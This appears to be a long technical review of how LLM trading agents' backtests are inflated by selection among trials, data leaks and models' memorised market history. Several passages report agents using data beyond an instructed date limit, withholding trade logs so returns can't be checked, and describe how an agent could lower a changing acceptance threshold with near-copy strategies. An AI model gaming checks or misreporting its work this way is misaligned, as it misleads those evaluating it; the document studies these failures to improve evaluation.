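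In the held-out period, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It returned 4.7% over four years, while holding the stocks in equal amounts returned 40.8%. The 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14, so the result is consistent with a worthless strategy but doesn't rule out a modest advantage. The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01 despite the poor result. Most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank while earning almost nothing.

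The same search with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did worse, with a best Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the design period and −0.33 afterwards. The results of five smaller searches with GPT-4.1 are harder to dismiss. All five produced strategies that trade on jumps in volatility and made money in the held-out period, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. Three of the five strategies were nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than five separate discoveries would. None passed the deflated Sharpe test, but with 18 trials over five years, luck alone would produce a best ratio of about 0.8, so even a strategy with a true ratio of 0.65 would usually fail.

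On the funds, two benchmarks passed the study's held-out test, which requires the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio to exclude zero. An S&P 500 index fund had a ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal-weight portfolio of all 39 funds had 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). The agent's best strategy had a ratio of 0.37 in the design period and −0.23 in the held-out period. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the nine years, so a held-out profit by itself is weak evidence that a strategy works.

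These passes show that the test can accept something, but not that it can detect alpha, because both benchmarks only earned the return from holding the market. Neither benchmark could have passed on the stocks, where the index fund's ratio of 0.67 over four years has a t-statistic of only 1.3. A strategy would need a held-out ratio of about 1 to pass there.

A log also omits any trials run outside the software. The study tested its author's own rules for trading gold and counted them as one trial because the author had fixed them in advance, but that count excludes any versions the author tried while developing them. The rules had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 in the design period and −0.12 afterwards, when holding gold had a Sharpe ratio of 1.04.

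### A leak that passes the deflated Sharpe test

The deflated Sharpe ratio did not catch look-ahead bias on its own. The restricted tools kept the agent from building a strategy with this bias, so the study's author added one by hand that received the next day's return as an input. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the held-out period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the highest possible value.

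Corrections for selection adjust only for luck, so they don't remove the effect of a leak, which raises the strategy's expected return in the backtest. By the formula for the best of many worthless strategies, it would take more than 10¹³⁰⁰ independent trials for chance to produce an expected best Sharpe ratio of 34.7 over five years. Testing on held-out data doesn't expose the leak either, because the same faulty input supplies future returns there too.

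A leaked strategy can also distort the test for strategies without leaks. Adding a single score of 34.7 to a log like the one above would widen the spread of scores enough to raise the luck threshold from 1.2 to about 9, and only the leaked strategy would then pass. The study left the planted strategy out of the log for this reason, but a researcher who hadn't noticed a leak wouldn't know to do so.

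*What survives honest evaluation?* calls the planted leak "intentionally extreme" and doesn't present it as a typical error. Anyone would question a Sharpe ratio of 35. The argument still applies to smaller leaks, although some will add too little to pass the deflated Sharpe ratio test. With 100 independent trials over five years, a strategy needs a measured ratio of about 1.9 to pass, so a leak that adds 1.0 to a worthless strategy would usually fail. Over 20 years the requirement falls to about 0.9 because luck has less effect on a longer backtest. The leak would still add 1.0, so the strategy would pass more often than not.

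The restricted tools kept future data out of the main search, but much of the winning strategy's score still came from selecting the best result.

### Agents that gather their own data

Restricted tools require someone to prepare the data first. Many people instead ask a general-purpose agent to find the data and write the backtest. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents respect a date limit. A language model played an investor with a particular strategy in mind, who revealed its details only when asked and told the agent not to use data from after a given date. The agents could search the web, use a financial data service and run code, and nothing hid later data from them. Four agents each attempted ten tasks three times, for a total of 120 sessions.

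| Sessions that passed each check | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Kimi Code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy matches the investor's | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 25 of 120 |
| All data within the date limit | 11 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 55 of 120 |
| Trades filled only after their signals | 21 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 63 of 120 |
| Trades reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 120 |

A session failed the date check if it delivered even one late row or no data at all, so not all of the 65 sessions that failed used future data. A model without tools had no data to deliver and failed in all 30 of its sessions. Time pressure may have contributed to the failures, since 70% of the agents' turns hit a five-minute limit.

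In 15 of the 35 sessions that satisfied the simulated investor, the agent used data from after the limit or filled a trade before its signal. In 29, it left out the trade log or the prices, so nobody could check the returns. A language model judging the conversation and report would still have accepted 17 of the 35. Two financial experts reviewed 60 failed sessions and attributed 53 of the failures to the agent, 4 to the evaluator and 3 to the simulated investor.

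Telling an agent the date limit is therefore not enough, and a program needs to check the data and trades the agent delivers. Agents can learn to pass such checks. Cao and colleagues gave Claude Code a memory that lasted between sessions and feedback after each one, and it passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task. Passing doesn't depend on profit, so lucky returns don't explain these results. But the feedback can reveal parts of the hidden strategy over many attempts, so the passes don't show how the agent would do on a new task.

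### Correcting for trials during the search

In the main search with restricted tools, Gençay applied the correction only after the agent had finished. Gençay then used the same system to apply it during the search. The program recalculates the luck threshold after every trial and accepts a strategy only if it beats both the previous best and the threshold. When the search ends, the program checks the accepted strategy against the final threshold. If the strategy fails, the program reports that the search found nothing.

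Of 37 searches with this correction, 36 reported no discovery, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. The held-out interval for every selected strategy in both groups included zero. The correction therefore changed what the searches reported, but there is no sign that it helped them find better strategies. The one strategy accepted with the correction had a held-out ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54. Its threshold was based only on the number of trials in its own search, not those in the other 36.

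These results don't show how often the correction would reject a good strategy, because Gençay didn't plant one with a real advantage. The held-out intervals typically extended about 0.9 either side of the estimate, so only a large advantage would have been detectable. In three exploratory searches that also used company accounts, the correction rejected every strategy, while searches without the correction chose strategies with held-out ratios as high as 0.77.

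The threshold can also be used to decide when to stop searching. One rule ended the search once the threshold had been at or above the best result for three trials in a row. All three searches with this rule stopped after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 each. Their held-out results were statistically similar to those of the full searches. In a market with more to find, though, such a rule could end the search before the agent reached a good strategy.

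An agent can also game a threshold that changes during the search. The threshold rises with both the number of trials and the standard deviation of their scores. Adding a strategy with an average score increases the count but lowers the standard deviation, and the second effect is larger, so the threshold falls. For example, 30 trials with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a threshold of 1.04. If the agent adds 30 more strategies that all score exactly the average, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the threshold to 0.82. A strategy with a ratio of 0.9 can now pass.

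Gençay tested this by inserting 30 near-average strategies into 12 recorded searches. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for the standard deviation, based on earlier searches, reduced the fall to 0.05. Never allowing the threshold to drop prevented the fall. However, an agent with an accepted strategy can still protect it by adding minor variations instead of trying a bold new idea, which might raise the threshold.

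There is little evidence that the models exploited this by themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not and 64% with a threshold that never fell. Each figure is the median of only three searches.

### When the trials are nearly the same

Counting every trial in full may be too harsh if many are near-copies. Gençay estimated that about 100 trials in these searches were equivalent to 6 to 8 independent series of returns by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. Using an effective count instead of the raw one would lower the luck threshold by 0.19 to 0.36.

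Lowering the main search's threshold of 1.21 by these amounts would raise its deflated Sharpe ratio to between about 0.93 and 0.97, which could be enough to meet the 0.95 requirement. This estimate is rough because the adjustment comes from other searches with the same system. The held-out ratio of 0.18 is more consistent with the stricter count, but its interval is too wide to be conclusive.

A raw count doesn't always set the threshold too high. Near-copies have similar scores, which lowers the standard deviation and therefore the threshold, partly offsetting the inflated count. Gençay keeps the raw count during the search because an agent could manipulate an effective count by trying many near-copies. These would reduce both the effective count and the standard deviation, so the threshold would fall even faster. An effective count calculated after the search avoids this problem if the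 agent didn't know it would be used.

### Logging a whole study

A log can cover the researchers' choices as well as the software's. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* tested whether language models that read company news can predict stock returns. Its log of 545 trials included every filter, model, baseline and strategy variant the researchers evaluated, and it allowed new entries but no deletions. The highest deflated Sharpe ratio among the strategies planned in advance was 0.024.

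Exploratory work later brought the log to 1,620 trials. Tripling the number of trials raises the luck threshold by only about 10%, so leaving 30 trials out of a log this long would hardly matter. But if a log listed ten trials and left out 30 others, the true threshold would be about 40% higher than the one calculated from the log.

The researchers also held back the results for January to July 2026 until they had fixed their plan. In the exploratory work, they tried 75 combinations of model and condition to find when the models' predictions worked better. Eight passed a strict rule on two quarters of 2025 data, but five of those changed sign on the 2026 data. Trading strategies built from these combinations had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs in the last quarter of 2025, but all lost money after costs in 2026.

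The study also discloses that the team's AI research assistant looked at two statistics from the 2026 data before the researchers designed the exploratory work, and that this influenced the design. An assistant can easily run such checks without anyone counting them, so the log needs to cover every look at the test data as well as every backtest.

### Private versions in model rankings

Selection can inflate a model's ranking in the same way. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only the best score. The paper identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

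To see how much luck could affect the scores, they submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena, which runs the ranking, correctly replied that the two scores were within each other's margins of error. But a company that keeps only the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference.

The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending Arena, objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ. It also distinguishes choosing a truly better version, which is a reasonable use of a benchmark, from choosing one with a lucky score. Arena estimates that luck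 adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins of error in the experiment with identical models imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 20 points. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers who ran the simulation work for Cohere, which enters models in the ranking.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows several private versions and shares their results only with the company. It marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes work like held-out data because the company chose the version before they were cast. A score based only on new votes reflects real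 differences in quality without the luck that helped the version get chosen, but an average that includes the old votes keeps some of that luck.

New data would take much longer to correct rankings of trading agents. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over three months has a standard error of about 2, so the best of 27 independent agents with no skill would have a ratio of about 4 on average. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 takes four years of new data. Until then, readers can judge the winning agent only if the ranking also reports how many versions of it the maker tried.

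## Market history stored in a model's weights

An LLM agent can pass every check described so far and still use what it learned in training about events after the decision date. Li calls this parametric look-ahead bias because the knowledge is stored in the model's weights, also known as parameters.

To apply Fonseca's test to a language model, a researcher would have to change the later training text as well as the later market data, and then train the model again. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, build their definition this way. They compare the real model with an imaginary twin, which comes from the same training procedure but uses only text available at time t. A decision is free of the bias if, given the same prompt,

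decision of the real model = decision of the twin trained on text available at t

For example, the twin might rate a 2007 article about house prices optimistic, while the real model, trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis, rates it negative. The article is a valid input because anyone could read it in 2007, so the bias comes from the model. Training a twin for every decision date would usually cost far too much, so most evidence for the bias is indirect.

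### Which knowledge counts as look-ahead

Parametric look-ahead bias can occur even if the model has never seen the text used in the test. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) discusses a related problem called training leakage, in which the test's own texts appear in the training data. Leakage is serious for exam-style benchmarks because a model can memorise the questions and answers word for word. In a backtest, a researcher could write a new question about a trade in March 2019, and the model might still know the outcome from news reports. Conversely, a model may have trained on the same March headlines that the backtest shows it, but that alone does no harm because investors had those headlines too.

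In a backtest, a model may use general knowledge that was available on the simulated date. An investor in 2019 knew that many retailers earn most of their profit before Christmas, so a model trading in a simulated 2019 may use that fact. A trading rule from a paper published in 2023 is just as general, but using it in the same test would be look-ahead bias.

Whether using a recalled fact is look-ahead bias also depends on the decision date. If a model recalls stock C's closing price for 30 April 2019, using it for a trade on 29 March 2019 is look-ahead bias, but using it for a trade that June is not, because the price was public by then.

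A vague belief is harder to classify. A model may recall no prices or dates for the chipmaker Nvidia but still treat it as a strong company. Li regards such a belief as legitimate if it is stable, and separates it from memory of particular dates by checking whether the model's confidence changes with the date. Under the twin definition, whether the belief is legitimate depends on when it could have formed. If it comes from Nvidia's success in the 2020s and leads the model to buy the stock in 2012, it is look-ahead bias, even though the model's confidence is the same on every date. Over a long backtest, such a belief could distort the results more than a remembered price, because the model would favour the same winner at every decision. The effect resembles survivorship bias, except that the list of winners is in the model.

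A model can also learn from later articles how to interpret earlier news. On 28 July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, point out that a model's training data probably include both the announcement and reports of the jump. In a backtest, the model may therefore rate the announcement more highly than an investor could have justified at the time.

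Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. Extracting names, dates and reported figures is usually safe, but forecasting and judging tone, risk or importance are not. A model trained on later text may pick out the risks that came true even when it is only asked to list those mentioned in a 2007 earnings call. An agent that summarises the news with one model and trades with another could therefore introduce this bias at either step.

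### Why data checks and explanations miss it

An audit of a backtest's data can't detect this bias, because the prompt may be correct. The model's stated reasons may not reveal it either. Gao and colleagues gave the Kodak headline to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which rated the news as good with full confidence. Its explanation was that the loan would improve the company's prospects, and it didn't mention the next day. In response to a separate prompt that contained only the company, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020, the model gave a probability of about 99.99% that the stock had risen.

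This doesn't show that the memory caused the first answer. The loan was plainly good news, and the headline reported that the shares had tripled, so a model with no memory of the next day could have answered the same way. But training on later coverage can make a model more likely to answer "good" or "buy" even when its response doesn't mention later events.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a model's forecasts about dates before its training cutoff are impossible to interpret from the answers alone. A correct forecast may come from skill or recall, and a wrong one may be a forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time.

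### What models can recall

A direct way to test a model's memory is to ask it for a figure without giving it any data. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did this with the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They asked for economic statistics and market prices by name and date. They also showed the model each day's front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* without the date and asked it when the headlines had appeared. The table compares the model's answers for dates before and after the cutoff.

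| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US GDP growth, average error | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| S&P 500 daily direction, correct | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Year of the headlines, correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Exact date of the headlines, correct | 47.0% | 7.9% |

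The S&P 500 results are the most relevant to trading. After the cutoff, the model's guesses were about 17% too low on average, as they would be if it repeated price levels from its training data while the market rose. When the researchers supplied the two previous closing prices, the average error was small both before the cutoff (0.50%) and after it (0.64%), because yesterday's price is a good guess for today's. The direction of the daily change is therefore a better test of recall than the error in the level. With those prices, the model got the direction right 81% of the time before the cutoff but only 54% after it.

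Some of the results after the cutoff come from very small samples, including six quarters of GDP growth and 17 months of unemployment figures. Recall may also end less cleanly than the other results suggest, because the exact-date score of 7.9% is far above chance. Either the headlines contained clues to the date or the training data included some later text.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also looked for memory in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. They embedded phrases that named a statistic and a date but not its value, then used a linear formula to predict the value from the embedding. For inflation, the predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual values, compared with 0.33 for a five-year average. This is weaker evidence of memory than the answers to direct questions, because embeddings of the date alone did almost as well (0.88). Inflation changes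 slowly, so a formula can predict it from values at nearby dates even if the model has stored no history. For GDP growth, the method had no predictive value.

In a newer test, part of rta-bench-1, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a stated cutoff of February 2026, how individual large US stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model received the stock's name and the window, but no market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80), where 1 means the right order and 0 means no relationship. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25 (−0.05 to 0.55).

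The two intervals overlap slightly, but the gap between the correlations is about 2.7 standard errors by a rough calculation that treats the samples as independent. The model could rank many of the moves correctly without having memorised a figure for every stock, if it knew which months were bad for the market and that oil companies did well in 2022 while technology companies did badly. Using that knowledge for a trade made in early 2022 would still be look-ahead bias.

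Other models recalled less. For 2022, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a correlation of 0.52 (0.26 to 0.72), Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.24 (−0.09 to 0.54), and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, had 0.06. This pattern is consistent with larger models remembering more, but the four models also differ in training data and age.

A poor recall score doesn't prove that a model has no memory of a period. Lopez-Lira and colleagues treat every such test as a lower bound on what the model remembers, since a different prompt may bring out information that the test missed.

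### Large companies and heavily covered dates

Recall is strongest for large companies and recent years. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted US stocks into five groups by market value, sampled 50 from each group every year, and asked GPT-4o for their month-end prices. The next table shows the results for the decade before the cutoff and the 15 months after it.

| | Average error, 2014 to September 2023 | Direction correct | Average error, October 2023 to 2024 | Direction correct |
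|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fifth | 3.2% | 79.5% | 27.3% | 46.4% |
| Middle fifth | 6.5% | 63.6% | 39.2% | 38.8% |
| Smallest fifth | 15.2% | 48.6% | 97.8% | 29.7% |

For the smallest companies, the model recalled the price level only roughly and did no better than chance on direction. For the largest, it got the direction right about four times in five. Its recall was worse for earlier years, and its average error for the largest companies was 11.3% over the whole period from 1990.

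The model's average error in recalling share prices was 0.4% for Meta but 36% for Apple, although both companies are very well known. Lopez-Lira and colleagues attribute the gap to Apple's longer price history. Stock splits may also have contributed, because Apple split its shares several times between 1990 and 2023 while Meta never did. If the model learned prices that websites had adjusted for later splits, comparing them with the original prices would produce large errors even if it remembered them accurately.

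Gao and colleagues examined which dates a model seems to remember. For 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, they asked Llama 3.3 70B whether the company's stock rose or fell the next trading day, giving only the name, ticker and date. The model could answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their recall score is

recall score = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

A score near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a score near 0 means it declines. The average was 0.41 over the whole period but reached about 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic brought unusually heavy coverage of markets. Scores in a similar test on companies' investment spending were much lower but also peaked in 2020, with another high point during the 2008 financial crisis. In 2024, after the model's cutoff, no stock score exceeded 0.0001.

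The score measures whether the model gives an answer, regardless of whether it is right. Leaning towards "up" predicted only slightly higher returns. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the two probabilities went with a return 0.13 percentage points higher the next day, while returns had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Llama therefore often seemed to have stored what a stock did on a particular day when it mostly hadn't. Wang's much higher correlations come from 20-day moves of very large companies, which are easier to reconstruct from general coverage.

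This uneven memory is another problem with testing agents on today's best-known companies, because models are especially likely to recall their histories.

### Four experiments on trading agents

In a recall test, a model answers direct questions about the past, but an agent in a backtest has to choose trades. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of memory in both agents and the models behind them. The models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages below may not apply to current models.

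To compare returns before and after the cutoff, the researchers ran five GPT-4o agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents) on stocks from the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. The earlier test covered the second and third quarters of 2021, and the later one covered the third and fourth quarters of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in each period. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

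Memory would produce this result, and choosing two periods with similar market returns rules out a difference in those returns as the explanation. But a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and all five agents used the same model in the same two periods, so their falls are not independent evidence. The falls may also have occurred because the market suited the agents less in 2024 or because the model's knowledge of companies had gone out of date. *Profit Mirage* reports that the agents kept between 28% and 50% of their returns, although it describes the returns as evaporating.

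Another experiment altered the agents' inputs for ten well-known stocks, using 30 important dates for each stock between January 2022 and June 2023. The researchers removed or changed news events, replaced price histories with averages or random walks, and altered technical indicators and company fundamentals. The share of predictions that stayed the same ranged from 69% for TradingAgents to 82% for FinMem. An agent that relied on its memory of the real outcome would behave like this, since editing the prompt doesn't change the outcome it remembers.

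An agent with a strong habit would also give matching answers. If an agent ignored its inputs and chose at random, buying 90% of the time and selling or holding 5% of the time each, two independent answers would match about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05²), the same rate as FinMem's. A fixed belief that famous technology companies are good investments would have a similar effect. The experiment shows that the agents responded too little to their inputs, which is a serious fault in a trading agent, but it does not show that memory was the cause. Repeating it on dates after the model's training cutoff would help distinguish the two explanations, because a habit would persist there but the model could not have memorized the outcomes.

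FinLake-Bench contains 2,000 questions about markets from January 2022 to June 2023. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 scored 85% on average for prices, 90% for trends, 90% for the best and worst performers on a date, and 93% for the effects of events. The price questions gave full credit only for answers within 1% and half credit within 3%, so guessing can't explain that score. The event questions are weaker evidence that the models remember market history. One is about how the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank affected technology stocks, and a reader with no memory of March 2023 could work out that they probably fell at first. The researchers didn't report results on comparable questions from after the cutoff, which would have shown how many points a model could earn by reasoning or guessing.

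The last experiment added market history to two small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning them (training them further on a chosen dataset). The training data covered 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, and the test covered January to June 2022, within that period. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for Qwen and from 55% to 77% for Llama. On data outside the training set, accuracy fell by 22% of its earlier level for Qwen and 18% for Llama.

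The rise shows that training on a period can improve a model's results in a backtest of that period without making it a better forecaster. It doesn't show how large this effect is in ordinary training, which may include a given price move only a few times among trillions of words, whereas fine-tuning concentrates on a narrow set of examples. The fall on unseen data is also common when a small model is trained too hard on narrow data, whether or not those data contain future prices.

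### From recall to trades

A model can remember an outcome and not use it in a trade. To test whether memory affects forecasts, Gao and colleagues combined their recall score with an ordinary forecast. Llama 3.3 70B rated each headline as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the stock. They then estimated

next-day return = a × rating + b × recall score + c × (rating × recall score) + other terms

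The other terms allow for differences between companies and between dates. If c is positive, the model's ratings predict returns better when its output indicates that it remembers the day. The estimates were a = 0.14 and c = 0.16, both in percentage points, with a t-statistic of 3.6 for c. A good headline predicted a return 0.14 points higher than a neutral one when the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher when it was 1. When the model used earnings calls to forecast companies' investment spending, c was also positive, but its t-statistic of 2.0 was barely above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

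This is the most direct evidence that recall affects forecasts, but the pattern has another possible explanation. The method assumes that the recall score is unrelated to how much the headline could predict without recall. Days that a model remembers tend to involve major stories, and headlines about major stories may contain more information about the next day's return. In that case, c would be positive even if memory had no effect on the forecasts.

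Gao and colleagues checked the result on headlines from 2024, after the cutoff, and found no significant effect (t = 1.1). That check is weak because the 2024 recall scores were all close to zero, so the regression had almost no variation in recall to use. The 2024 data do show that memory isn't the only source of the model's predictions. A one-step improvement in the headline rating was associated with a return 0.44 points higher that year, about twice the 0.21 points for 2012 to 2023.

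Wang found that a model could recall market history but showed no sign of using it to forecast. GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the best memory of 2022, forecast stocks' next 20 days from the same data with and without their names. Wang scored the forecasts by the chance that the model ranks a stock that rose above one that fell, which is 0.5 for random guesses. Adding the names lowered this score by 0.047, though using memory should have raised it. Wang warns that the same may not hold for other tasks, and Lopez-Lira and colleagues' point about prompts suggests why. A question about how a stock moved in a particular month directly requests recall, while a page of indicators followed by a request for a forecast may not prompt it.

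The trading runs also suggest that Luna did not act on any memory of 2022, since a trader who did would have held very little stock that year. In six runs through 2022 with real names and dates, Luna lost 9.7% on average, 6 percentage points more than when Wang disguised them, mainly because it held more stock in a falling market. Its alpha was slightly better with the real names (−0.2% a year against −3.0%), but that gap is small enough to be noise.

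## Estimating how much memorisation inflates a score

An agent may still have some skill even if its model has memorised the test period, so readers of its backtest need to know how much of the score came from memorisation. Most researchers estimate this by comparing the model's results before and after its training cutoff.

### The before-and-after argument

The comparison rests on three premises:

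1. The model did better before its cutoff than after it.
2. The two periods were otherwise comparable.
3. A model's honest skill doesn't depend on how far the test period is from its cutoff.

If all three hold, memorisation is the only remaining explanation for the difference. *Profit Mirage* applied this reasoning to its five agents, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) turned the comparison into a benchmark.

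Benhenda used AI Hedge Fund, a popular open-source program in which copies of a model act as analysts, a risk manager and a portfolio manager. At the start of each month, the agents divided their money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. One test ran from April to September 2021 and the other from July to December 2024. Buying and holding the five stocks returned about 25% in each period, and this similarity is the argument for the second premise.

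Meta's Llama 3.1 models have a stated cutoff of December 2023, and DeepSeek 3.2 has one of July 2024. The later test therefore falls entirely after the Llama cutoff and almost entirely after the DeepSeek cutoff. Benhenda also ran three commercial models called Pitinf, whose knowledge effectively ends in January 2020, before both tests, and several trading rules that use no language model. The table shows each strategy's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points.

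| | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random weights | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |
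| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |

The ordinary models clearly did better in 2021, so the first premise holds. The second premise is doubtful, because the results of strategies that involve no memorisation also rose or fell by about 10 points. The ordinary models fell by only 4 to 11 points more than the rule that buys recent losers. Benhenda gives one result per model and period, and a single result can vary a lot by chance. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

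The Pitinf models are better evidence, since they ran in the same program over the same months and their results held steady. But Pitinf-Small stayed within 0.3 points of the buy-and-hold return in both periods. An agent that hardly traded would do the same, so its steadiness is weak evidence about memory. With only five stocks, a model's result also depends heavily on which one or two it happened to favour.

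Similar market returns are only weak evidence that two periods are comparable, and periods are hard to compare in other fields too. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the scores of two unchanged GPT-5.6 models declined over time on one dataset and improved on another.

### Recency

The third premise fails even if the two periods are perfectly matched. In a simulated April 2021, Llama's legitimate background knowledge runs up to the decision date, because its training data include the preceding months. In October 2024, its most recent knowledge is ten months old. A version of Llama with no memory of later prices would therefore still be better informed in the 2021 test.

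*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) calls this legitimate advantage recency. It tends to be largest near the cutoff, because training data cover recent periods more densely and a model's knowledge goes stale afterwards. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that their forecasting accuracy fell between January 2020 and December 2024, both before and after the models' cutoffs.

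Zhang and Stadie tested whether recency alone could produce the gap that suggests memorisation by running the before-and-after comparison on questions whose answers the models could not have memorised. They took yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each of five models, they kept only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, which left between 332 and 767 questions per model. They then split each model's questions at the middle date and compared the earlier half with the later half.

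The score was the crowd's squared error minus the model's, so a higher score means the model did better relative to the crowd. Four of the five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, scored 0.044 to 0.061 higher on the earlier half. An auditor would have concluded from this gap that all four remembered the answers, which didn't exist when their training data ended. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which could be due to chance.

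MiniMax-M3 also had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test. When Zhang and Stadie compared all five models over the same months, March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. It is therefore unlikely that one company had misstated its cutoff, because its model's gap should then have persisted.

The result doesn't prove that stale knowledge caused the gaps. The 2025 questions may have been easier for all the models than the 2026 ones, which would violate the second premise. Either way, the comparison indicated memorisation where there was none. Recency may also matter less for trading agents, which usually get current prices and news, whereas these models received only the question, its rules and its date.

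### Why scores alone cannot settle the matter

Zhang and Stadie prove that no comparison of scores can separate skill, recency and memory without outside information. For questions before the cutoff,

measured error = honest error − gain from memory

The honest error is what the model would have scored using only legitimate knowledge. After the cutoff the gain is zero, so the measured error is the honest one. Before the cutoff, a backtest reveals only the difference between the two unknown terms. If recency can make honest skill vary with the date in any way, the honest error could be anything from the measured error up to the maximum of 1, and therefore

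0 ≤ average inflation ≤ 1 − average measured error before the cutoff

Memorisation could have inflated the score of a model with an average squared error of 0.15 by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Adding questions makes the 0.15 more precise but does not narrow this range.

The upper end is extreme because it assumes that, without memorisation, the model would be certain and wrong on every question. If the model would instead do at least as well as answering 50% every time, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.10, which is still too wide to distinguish a clean model from a badly contaminated one.

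Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out memorisation either, because memorisation may have raised an earlier score that would otherwise have been lower. This may have happened with the headline ratings that Gao and colleagues collected from Llama 3.3 70B. The ratings predicted returns about twice as strongly after the cutoff as before it, so comparing the two periods would not have revealed a problem, but the researchers' own test found signs of memorisation before the cutoff.

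### How much a partial memory is worth

A model seldom recalls an outcome perfectly. Zhang and Stadie describe a partial memory as a pull from the honest forecast towards what happened:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w runs from 0 (no memory) to 1 (full memory). The pull multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)², so

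gain from memory = honest squared error × w × (2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 0.6 chance to an event that then happens. Its squared error would be 0.4² = 0.16, all of which perfect recall would remove. If partial recall moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the squared error falls to 0.04, a reduction of three quarters. Moving the forecast only 30% of the way still cuts the squared error by 51%.

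The table applies a half memory to three events that all happened.

| Honest forecast | Squared error | Forecast with half memory | Squared error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

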